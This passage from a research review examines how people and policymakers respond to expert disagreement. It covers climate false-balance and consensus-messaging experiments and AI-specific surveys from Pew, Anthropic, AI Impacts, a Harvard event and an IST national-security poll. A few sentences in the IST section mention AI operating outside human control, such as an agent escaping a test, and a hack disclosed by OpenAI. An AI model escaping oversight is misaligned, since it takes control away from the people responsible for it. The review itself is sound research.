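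He considers dilution the least likely, because two moderate comments, which also added little information to the table, did not make the films harder to tell apart in the same way. This is weak evidence, since the group with moderate comments scored between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between the remaining three explanations, and more than one may be correct.

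### Telling readers where most experts stand

Koehler's participants had to draw their own conclusion from a table. Stating the conclusion for readers, as journalists do in weight-of-evidence reporting, seems to work better. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments in which people read contrarian views on climate change, either alone or paired with the view of most scientists. Both formats lowered readers' estimates of how much experts agree. But the estimates did not fall among people who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science.

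The effect on readers was the same whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) gives politicians as an example of the non-experts who appear alongside climate scientists in the news. Goldman and Anderson expect a careful layperson to give such people less weight than experts, but these readers apparently did not. If people respond similarly to coverage of AI, the BBC's clips of Altman, Huang and Sanders could affect viewers' impression of expert opinion about as much as clips of three researchers would.

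David Rapp's explanation is that people tend to treat whatever they can easily recall as true, so a claim that a newspaper prints only for balance may still influence them later. A reminder of the majority view gives them something else to recall. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp said that people do use such reminders.

Other researchers found the remedy weaker. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016) concluded in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* that it removes "some of the uncertainty" readers feel after a lopsided dispute. According to Koehler, vague wording, such as describing an expert as one of the few who disagree, may not fully solve the problem. Another experiment he cites found that figures worked better when accompanied by a photograph of scientists.

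### Five guests against one

Television producers can also show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the larger side. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this approach on 887 people, nearly all German university students. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which a guest questioned the vaccine's safety and the honesty of the health authorities. Some versions of the discussion had three defenders of the vaccine and three opponents, while others had five defenders and one opponent.

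The students became less willing to get vaccinated after watching, and a panel of five defenders and one opponent did not reliably reduce this effect. In the first experiment, with 101 students, the panel seemed to help slightly when a defender answered the opponent, but the second, with 390, did not show this benefit. Only one guest on each side spoke in those experiments, so Schmid and colleagues had all the guests speak in the third. Outnumbering the opponent still had no measurable benefit. At least 80% of the students in the two larger experiments could recall exactly how many defenders there were, so most had noticed the imbalance.

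A producer therefore could not count on a panel of three doubters and one optimist to convey the split over scaling. However, Schmid and colleagues measured what the students thought of the vaccine, not what they believed about experts in general. An unequal panel might correct their beliefs about experts without changing their opinion of the vaccine.

They also tried a short warning before the discussion, explaining that media reports can give a poorly supported position too much weight, without saying that this program would do so. In the second experiment, the warning protected the students' attitudes, intention to get vaccinated and confidence in the vaccine. In the third, it protected intention and confidence but had no significant effect on attitudes. A direct answer from a defender had a larger effect. In the third experiment, it accounted for about 13% of the otherwise unexplained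 variation in how far intentions changed, compared with about 2% for the warning.

### Messages about consensus

If people misjudge how much experts agree, the obvious correction is to tell them. Climate campaigners have done this for years, usually by saying that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Some researchers call the perception that scientists agree a "gateway belief", because they think people who learn of the agreement will come to accept the science and then support action.

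Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,104 participants had read either a message about the scientific consensus on climate change or unrelated news. The message raised the average estimate of agreement among scientists by 12.8 percentage points. But belief that climate change is happening was only 1.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than in the comparison group, and support for action was only 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

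Kahan slightly overstates his findings when he calls these differences trivial. The support figures he reports are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. Many participants also started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise.

Other results are mixed. Deryugina and Shurchkov, in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, found that the information they provided changed beliefs about climate change at first but did not increase support for policies or donations of real money. The change in belief had faded six months later. Rode and colleagues (2021) found that a consensus statement in a news article changed readers' estimates of scientific agreement but no other attitude. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) tested six kinds of message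 meant to prepare people for disinformation, including one about consensus, and found no evidence that any of them strengthened belief in climate change. By contrast, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) starts from the premise that consensus messages increase belief, worry and support for public action in the United States.

These messages seem to usually correct people's beliefs about what experts think, with smaller and less reliable effects on their beliefs about the subject itself. Knowing what experts think has some value in itself for a policymaker, but a legislator who learns how AI researchers are divided won't necessarily vote differently.

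The correction can also fail when people hear the consensus itself disputed. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), a study with 2,167 participants, a consensus message raised perceived agreement among scientists by about 20 points. When people also read a message denying that a consensus existed, the gain disappeared. That second message disputed whether scientists agree, whereas the contrarians in Imundo and Rapp's experiments argued about the climate. Climate scientists can respond by pointing to many surveys and reviews with similar results. Figures on AI experts' views are harder to defend, because a critic can fairly object that only 15% of the researchers invited to the Expert Survey took part, or that two similar questions produced dates 69 years apart.

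### How long accurate information lasts

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. Nyhan, Porter and Wood followed people for longer in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022). They surveyed the same Americans in four waves, the last with 2,898 people, and randomly varied what each person read about climate change. Articles on the science made beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, even among Republicans and people who rejected human-caused warming, but both effects faded with time.

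Skeptical opinion articles could cancel what remained, while news stories about the parties fighting over climate policy did not. George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022) adds that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief after reading the opinion articles. The effects may have differed because a columnist who argues that the science is wrong gives readers more reasons to change their minds than a report on a quarrel in Congress does, though the experiment does not establish this.

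A single article is a small intervention. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025), 935 climate skeptics were given one article each. Their belief that the problem is urgent rose by 0.23 standard deviations, but a combined measure that included policy support, personal action and donations rose by only 0.07. Advertising campaigns can have larger effects. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026), people targeted by one campaign had more than twice the odds of holding an accurate belief about the speed of climate change, and the difference persisted 229 days after the launch. Another campaign had a lasting effect on support for green energy, and a third showed no significant effect.

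Forgetting doesn't depend on whether experts agree, so officials probably forget what they learn from a briefing on AI, just as readers forget what they learn about the climate. The effect of repetition should also carry over to claims about AI. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that seeing a climate-skeptical claim just once before makes it seem truer, even in samples where at least 90% of people accepted human-caused warming. The AI forecasts that reporters quote most often could gain credibility in the same way, whichever camp they come from.

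### Without a known majority

The word "damage" makes sense in the vaccine experiments because the opponent was wrong. If a viewer hears LeCun and becomes less sure that superintelligence is near, researchers can't tell whether the viewer's belief has become less accurate. Becoming less certain may even be the right response to learning that a well-qualified person disagrees. The experiments therefore can't show that balanced coverage of AI timelines misleads people, and a corrective message couldn't cite a consensus on those timelines because there isn't one.

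The warning that Schmid and colleagues used would also be risky in debates about AI capabilities. It prepares viewers of a vaccine debate for a guest whose case is weak, but it would encourage viewers of a debate between Hinton and LeCun to dismiss whichever man they already disliked.

People neglect how speakers were selected whether or not one side has a majority. In the film experiment, Koehler told people that the comments came from the most positive and most negative reviews, and the comments still influenced them. He suggests drawing attention to the selection to test one of his explanations. Viewers of a program about AI seldom learn that a producer picked the guests because they disagree, and seldom see how many experts hold each view. The presenter could draw attention to the selection by saying how the program found its guests, which would not favor either of them, but none of the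 experiments here tried this on a disputed subject.

The tendency to settle on the midpoint between experts, if it is real, should also persist. It is harmless when experts split about evenly between yes and no, but it can mislead when the question asks for a probability, as with Yampolskiy and LeCun, or for a date. Suppose one guest expects human-level AI in 2028 and the other in 2100. A viewer who settles halfway will say 2064, 17 years later than the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the 2023 Expert Survey.

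Inviting two moderates might bring the viewer's guess closer to 2047, but it would not show how widely AI researchers' individual forecasts vary. In Koehler's experiment, moderate comments made critics look more united than they were. A range, such as the dates between which half of the forecasts fall, would show the variation better than any pair of guests.

People can be right that experts disagree and still draw a bad conclusion from it. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (2018) notes that people who believe climate scientists disagree are less willing to endorse corrective action. Experts do disagree about AI but, as Marcus argues, uncertainty is not in itself a reason to wait.

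### How people explain expert disputes

How non-experts respond to expert disagreement depends partly on what they think caused it. Someone who blames incompetence may stop listening to experts altogether, while someone who blames money will look for an expert with no financial stake. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) studied this using forecasts, which makes it unusually relevant to AI, although none of the forecasts was about AI.

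In the study, 342 Americans each rated seven of 56 forecasts about health, politics, terrorism, climate change, economics, crime and the environment, such as whether most cancers will be curable in 50 years. For each forecast, they judged how often experts disagree about the matter, how complex and how random it is, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and candid the experts are.

Dieckmann and colleagues averaged the ratings for each forecast and looked for the qualities that went with more perceived disagreement, rather than asking people directly why experts disagree. They ran this analysis separately for people who scored higher and lower on tests of reasoning and numerical skill, and for people who felt more and less informed about the subject.

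| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement | Share of the variation between forecasts that this accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | More complexity, more randomness and more biased experts | 46% |
| Lower test scores | Less credible and competent experts | 11% |
| Felt informed | More biased experts | 25% |
| Felt uninformed | Less credible and competent experts | 20% |

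People with more education had higher test scores, so the researchers conclude that when experts disagree, the less educated tend to blame incompetence, while the most educated tend to blame a complex and random world, as well as bias. How informed people felt was unrelated to their test scores. Those who felt more informed were more suspicious of the experts' motives, but not more likely to appreciate how hard forecasting is.

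These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A person who already thinks economists are incompetent may assume that they disagree a lot. The pattern for people with lower scores is also weak. The ratings did not depend on whether a forecast was for six months or 50 years ahead, which is surprising because distant events are usually harder to predict. If people also disregard the time horizon of AI forecasts, they may judge an expert forecasting 2070 by the same standard as one forecasting next spring.

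Later work supports the three broad kinds of explanation but complicates the link with education. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, grouped people's reasons under the research process and competence, interests and values, and complexity and uncertainty. They found that attitudes and worldviews, such as general distrust of science, predicted people's choice of reasons better than knowledge or skill did. They also review a Finnish study of disputes over food additives in which it was educated people who favored self-interest as an explanation, while less educated people pointed to how hard scientific knowledge is to get.

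For AI, the most telling result in their review comes from Thomm and colleagues, who varied where the disputing scientists worked. Their German participants attributed the dispute more to the scientists' motives when one worked in industry and the other at a university. News about AI often presents this pairing, and talk of hype, sales pitches and regulatory capture suggests a motive. The companies' interests are real, but Koçak and colleagues traced most of the disagreement about existential risk to causal claims and forecasts, which is closer to explaining the dispute by the complexity of the subject.

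Dieckmann and Johnson suggest that people may see self-interest more easily in a dispute between two individuals than in one between large groups, whose members have many different employers. If so, a reporter covering two opposing experts might lead readers to think less about who pays them by mentioning that hundreds of researchers disagree on the same question.

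## How the public responds to expert claims about AI

The few experiments on AI itself are easy to misread because they measure different things. After hearing an expert, a person may believe a claim about what AI can do, start to worry about AI, or decide that the government should regulate it. Any one of these can happen without the others, and surveys suggest that many ordinary people hold views as mixed as Marcus's.

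### What people believe before an expert speaks

In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions about AI's future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

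According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees surveyed had similar views of what AI can do now but different forecasts. The gap may be partly because people's beliefs about AI influence whether they take these jobs, but the employees also get more out of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the employees and 26% of the other adults said that it cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less.

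In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so belief in AI's capability and worry about it are connected, but only loosely. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026), a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, found that 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never did. Daily users may have learned AI's limits, or people who like AI may use it more.

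The best comparison of how much experts and the public worry about AI comes from two 2024 surveys. The Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
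| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that regulation will not go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | about 60% |

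Most of the experts weren't especially worried about AI, and as a group they were less afraid of it than the public was. But they were nearly as likely as the public to worry that regulation would be too weak, so support for regulation is a poor measure of how much people fear AI.

The public may have good reasons for being gloomier. The experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% compared with 24%), and both groups could be right about their own prospects. But the public doesn't always expect more disruption than experts do. Only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of the experts.

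The experts Pew surveyed do not represent the whole field. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and Pew did not weight the answers because nobody knows the makeup of the profession well enough to do so. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

Public worry has changed little since then. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier and 51% in 2024. AI improved greatly over those two years, so stronger evidence of capability does not seem to raise general worry by itself. But the June survey came before the Hugging Face hack in July.

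People can also accept that AI is capable without wanting it. In Anthropic's larger survey, 75% thought AI was at least as good as people at research tasks, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in such tasks in their own jobs. They were more willing to accept AI for tasks they thought it did well, but far less than their ratings would suggest. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a similar split in an October poll of over 7,300 adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Overall sentiment in that poll scored 42 out of 100.

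Support for regulation is the least divided of the three outcomes. Anthropic found that 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Support was 74% among people who used AI daily both at work and at home, although they worried less than others about every harm on the list. Support for regulation does not imply trust in the regulator. According to The Next Web (2026), a recent Pew survey found that 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively.

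### When the expert figure is 5%

AI Impacts, the group behind the Expert Survey, has tested arguments about AI risk on the American public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes polls of about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the likelihood again. One argument was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

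In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technologies. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective, and readers discussing the results noted that it had lowered people's estimates.

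The number in the argument may explain what looks like distrust of experts. According to one of those readers, the argument was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The participants had started with a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 24%, so at least half of them learned that experts thought extinction less than half as likely as they did.

Suppose everyone moved a tenth of the way from their first estimate toward 5%. A person who started at 2% would rise to 2.3%, but the average would fall by 1.9 points, from 24% to 22.1%. That fall is larger than the rise produced by the arguments as a whole. If this happened, the participants lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts at least a little.

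Campaigners cite the 5% figure because they find it alarming, but it can also reassure people. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) responded "Phew" and then asked whether 5% was good or bad. IT Brew called the figure an average, but it is a median, the middle answer when all are ranked. The same researchers' mean answer to the question was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean would have been higher than the typical participant's estimate.

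The choice of expert in an "appeal to expert opinion" matters even more. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign website, quotes Hinton as putting the risk at "more than 50 percent". A message that cited Hinton would presumably have raised most people's estimates of the risk, while one that cited LeCun would have lowered them.

AI Impacts did not test the explanation by giving other people a different figure. The exact wording participants saw is also uncertain, because the published list of arguments, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), gives the range as 0.4% to 5%. If participants saw that range, it should have pulled their estimates down further. One reader suggested that people had exaggerated their first estimates, since the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine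 chance of extinction. The expert figure might then have prompted more honest answers.

The 5% figure may not be the whole explanation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a reader was surprised that expert opinion was the least compelling argument there too. Many readers of that forum follow the subject closely, so they probably already knew the figure. They may have been thinking of the objection that Grace and Young list beside the argument, that most of the experts have no demonstrated skill at forecasting.

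AI Impacts calls its own poll "small and scrappy". If participants were divided evenly, only about 45 people would have rated each argument in the main round. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number. Participants even rated the argument about music third most compelling. The exact order of the other arguments therefore deserves little weight.

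The result was clearer in an earlier round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. Many participants lowered their estimates even though they said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The unanswered objections evidently mattered more than the argument, but it remains an open question how people respond when an expert answers them.

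### An evening at Harvard

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at a public event in March 2026. Soares had co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

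About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered the survey both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

| How much people said they already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
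|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Kestin and Soares conclude that such events can change people's minds, especially those of newcomers. The pattern is plausible, since people who have already heard an argument learn less from hearing it again, but the groups are small. Only nine newcomers (60%) moved up, and only two experts (20%) moved down.

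The audience was also far from typical. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Of those surveyed, 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll with the same wording. The event is therefore weak evidence of how someone who considers the subject silly would react.

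Soares was the main speaker and an author of the study, so he was measuring his own persuasiveness. Kestin and Soares publish the results that weaken their case, including those for the two experts, and acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. But the study had no control group that answered the same questions after, for example, a talk on another subject, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from social pressure or from taking the survey twice.

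Another weakness of the questionnaire was that it asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone who had just heard an hour of unfamiliar arguments might well decide they had known only "a little", while someone who heard nothing surprising might report knowing "a great deal". That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if actual knowledge made no difference.

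The answers also came in seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide. The median estimate rose one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares summarize as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rise of about six points describes the typical change much better.

People also became more confident, especially newcomers, whose average confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had thought the matter through and updated their beliefs. It could equally be a warning sign, because an hour with one skilled advocate would probably make newcomers more confident whether or not the advocate was right, and they are the least able to notice what the advocate left out. Newcomers' estimates were similar to the experts' before the event and higher afterward.

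Kestin questioned Soares but had no rival view to defend. Soares could answer each objection, and nobody with comparable expertise was there to reply. In Goldman's terms, the audience saw one expert handle criticism well but couldn't compare him with another.

### Articles and headlines about AI

In May 2024, researchers had about 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read one on its risks. Both articles covered subjects such as health care, education, jobs and public safety.

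The benefits article raised people's expectations of AI's effects in these areas by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the risks article lowered them by 0.80. An earlier experiment found much smaller effects, apparently because its one-sentence messages gave people less information than a full article. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no message, 59% after a positive sentence and 55% after a negative one.

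Opinions about regulation changed less. The risks article raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on expectations, and the benefits article did not reduce that support. A scaling optimist may therefore convince people that AI will improve their lives without making them less supportive of regulation. The risks article also made people slightly more likely to say that science creates new problems rather than solving old ones, so experts who warn about AI may weaken confidence in science as a whole.

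*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,491 Americans. Half read three paragraphs of news about specific AI advances, and the other half read three about scientific advances that did not involve AI. The subjects were language, medicine and romantic relationships. People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones in every field, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships.

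The large gaps are less informative than they look, because the paragraphs differed in more than whether they mentioned AI. On language, one group read about what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do, and the other about how babies learn to talk. On relationships, one group read about romance with chatbots, and the other about brain chemicals involved in love. People could believe what they read about the chatbots and still not "trust" them. The medical paragraphs, on detecting cervical cancer and treating ovarian cancer, were the most alike and had the smallest gap.

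Poor understanding explained little of the gap. Nikolova and Angrisani estimated how much of it was explained by people's fear, excitement, understanding of the advance and belief that it benefits humanity. Together, these four factors accounted for about 90% of the gap in medicine, where excitement contributed the most and understanding almost nothing. In language, fear contributed the most. Explaining the technology more clearly may therefore do little to win people over, although this kind of analysis can't prove that the feelings caused the distrust.

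Critics such as Ball and the writers at Jacobin fear that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential danger. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

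Headlines about existential danger made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The third experiment, which was the largest, found no drop. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

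Hoes and Gilardi also show how easily researchers can combine different beliefs in one question. Their first experiment asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. A respondent who thought AI could cause a disaster, but probably would not, had no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and, in their third experiment, asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately.

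The results are good evidence that readers can worry about more than one problem at a time. But critics of extinction talk also worry about editors and legislators, who have limited space and time. Stories about extinction could crowd out other problems on front pages and in committees even if readers remain concerned about both.

### Whom people trust on AI

None of these articles or headlines tested whether the same claim is more convincing from one expert than from another, but surveys offer a rough guide. In the larger survey by Anthropic, itself an AI company, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. 20% trusted the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies.

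However, the question was about making decisions, and people can trust someone to describe a technology without wanting that person to control it. A voter might believe an Anthropic engineer about what a model can do but want someone else to decide whether to release it. The label "independent expert" also doesn't help much in choosing between experts who disagree, because Hinton would probably qualify, and so would many university researchers who share LeCun's doubts about scaling.

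Political loyalty may affect trust in experts more than it affects opinions about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue in the United States, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If AI becomes a party issue, their similar views of the technology could diverge because they listen to different people.

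The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction relied heavily on the names of its signatories. Researchers have asked people who reject the statement for their reasons, but caution that the answers may be rationalizations, because people often don't know what caused their opinions. One reader suggested that people ask themselves whether others like them are worried, and that most of the public messengers on AI risk are white men. The researchers replied that women had been more supportive than men of a pause and of regulation, and more inclined to expect harm, which fits poorly with this theory. They agreed that an experiment could settle the matter by having different messengers deliver the same message.

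The AI experiments described here show that the public's views of AI can change, but not how people choose when experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree. None of the experiments set a named scaling optimist against a named skeptic. Soares faced a moderator, AI Impacts summarized experts as a group, and the mock articles presented one side at a time.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to hear from Hinton, LeCun, both or neither. To test Goldman's cues one at a time, researchers could tell some participants that the two men share a Turing Award, others who pays each man, and others how each man's past forecasts turned out. They would ask separately about AI capability, worry and regulation, and ask again some weeks later, since the effects of the climate articles faded. If they also asked for predictions that could be checked within a year, they could find out whether hearing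 both men made people's forecasts more accurate.

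## What surveys and experiments show about policymakers

Unlike the voters in these experiments, officials can invite an expert to explain a claim in person, and many have staff to check the answer. But officials range from township board members who have hardly thought about AI to retired generals who work on it professionally, and surveys of these two groups produce very different results.

### What national security specialists expect

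*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American specialists in fields such as defense, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, half of them for ten years or more.

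Most respondents expected rapid progress, with 63% predicting AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035. IST defined these systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median forecast for the move from these systems to superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought it would never happen.

IST also asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The wording may explain some of this spread, because it covers both an AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend and an AI that nobody can ever switch off. The survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which someone who reads the question loosely might now count as AI operating outside human control.

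More specific questions drew lower estimates. Of the respondents, 26% gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most of the others chose lower figures, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The AI researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey gave a much later date for human-level AI, but their median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but these respondents seem to expect human-level AI early and have relatively little fear of extinction, a combination that a single scale from "skeptic" to "believer" can't represent.

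The respondents are unusual even among officials. IST found them through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered each $150 to complete the survey. It invited 350 people. Of those who took part, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

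The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. A sponsor can still influence which questions a survey includes, and this survey included several about catastrophe and loss of control.

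IST's leaders also presented some results as more alarming than they were. The foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Of those, about 25 put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it in a lower range. The "majority" is the first two groups combined, which is less than a third of the whole sample. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate of 33% doesn't support that. Someone who attended the launch but didn't read the report would have come away with a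 mistaken idea of what policymakers think.

In their written comments, the respondents disagreed about AI much as experts do. One considered a breakthrough toward AGI "inevitable", while another thought people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI. The respondents agreed more about why officials find such claims hard to judge. Many wrote that the government has too few technical experts and so depends on what companies tell it. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality".

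### Local officials and legislators

Most elected officials have had far less contact with the subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% said they would. Many had little reason to study AI, since 57% thought their local governments were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. These answers are more than three years old, and some of those officials have probably had to learn about AI since.

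Local officials felt uninformed but still formed opinions and changed them. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves of the survey, and their answers changed sharply.

| View of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
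| Republicans who say so | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who say so | 75% | 84% |

Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other causes. But nothing in those twelve months settled whether scaling leads to AGI or how dangerous AGI would be. The officials were more likely reacting to a striking product and its publicity than working out which experts were right. If so, the next striking product could change their views again, in either direction.

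The newest survey of national legislators comes from Britain. In early 2026, the communications consultancy Teneo had a polling company ask 102 members of Parliament (MPs) which of six arguments against wider use of AI would most persuade MPs. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports that 31% chose fraud and abuse, 29% chose the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible harm, and 17% chose the loss of middle-income jobs. Labour and Conservative members gave broadly similar answers, though the sample included just 21 Conservatives.

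Asked which reassurance would work best, a third of the MPs chose the argument that AI will augment more jobs than it replaces, a quarter chose human oversight of AI decisions, and only 10% chose the fact that a government institute tests advanced models before release. If these MPs judge their colleagues correctly, a forecast about employment will reassure Parliament more than technical evaluations will, though the forecast is much harder to check.

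But the MPs were predicting what would persuade MPs, and people don't always predict this well. In a separate Teneo experiment on the public, readers rated a message about safe and responsible AI as especially believable and relevant, but 45% of them supported more use of AI, the same share as in a group that read no message. A message about better public services raised support to 56%. Teneo sells advice on persuasive arguments, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of argument matters and that technology companies choose badly.

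### How officials respond to evidence

Economists have studied how officials respond to new evidence, mostly on subjects where researchers can measure the right answer. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, broadly defined to include program officers and mid-level staff in government ministries. The rest were researchers and staff of aid agencies.

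Vivalt and Coville asked each participant to assign probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary program to raise school enrollment. Participants then saw the results of two imaginary studies and assigned the probabilities again. The researchers randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

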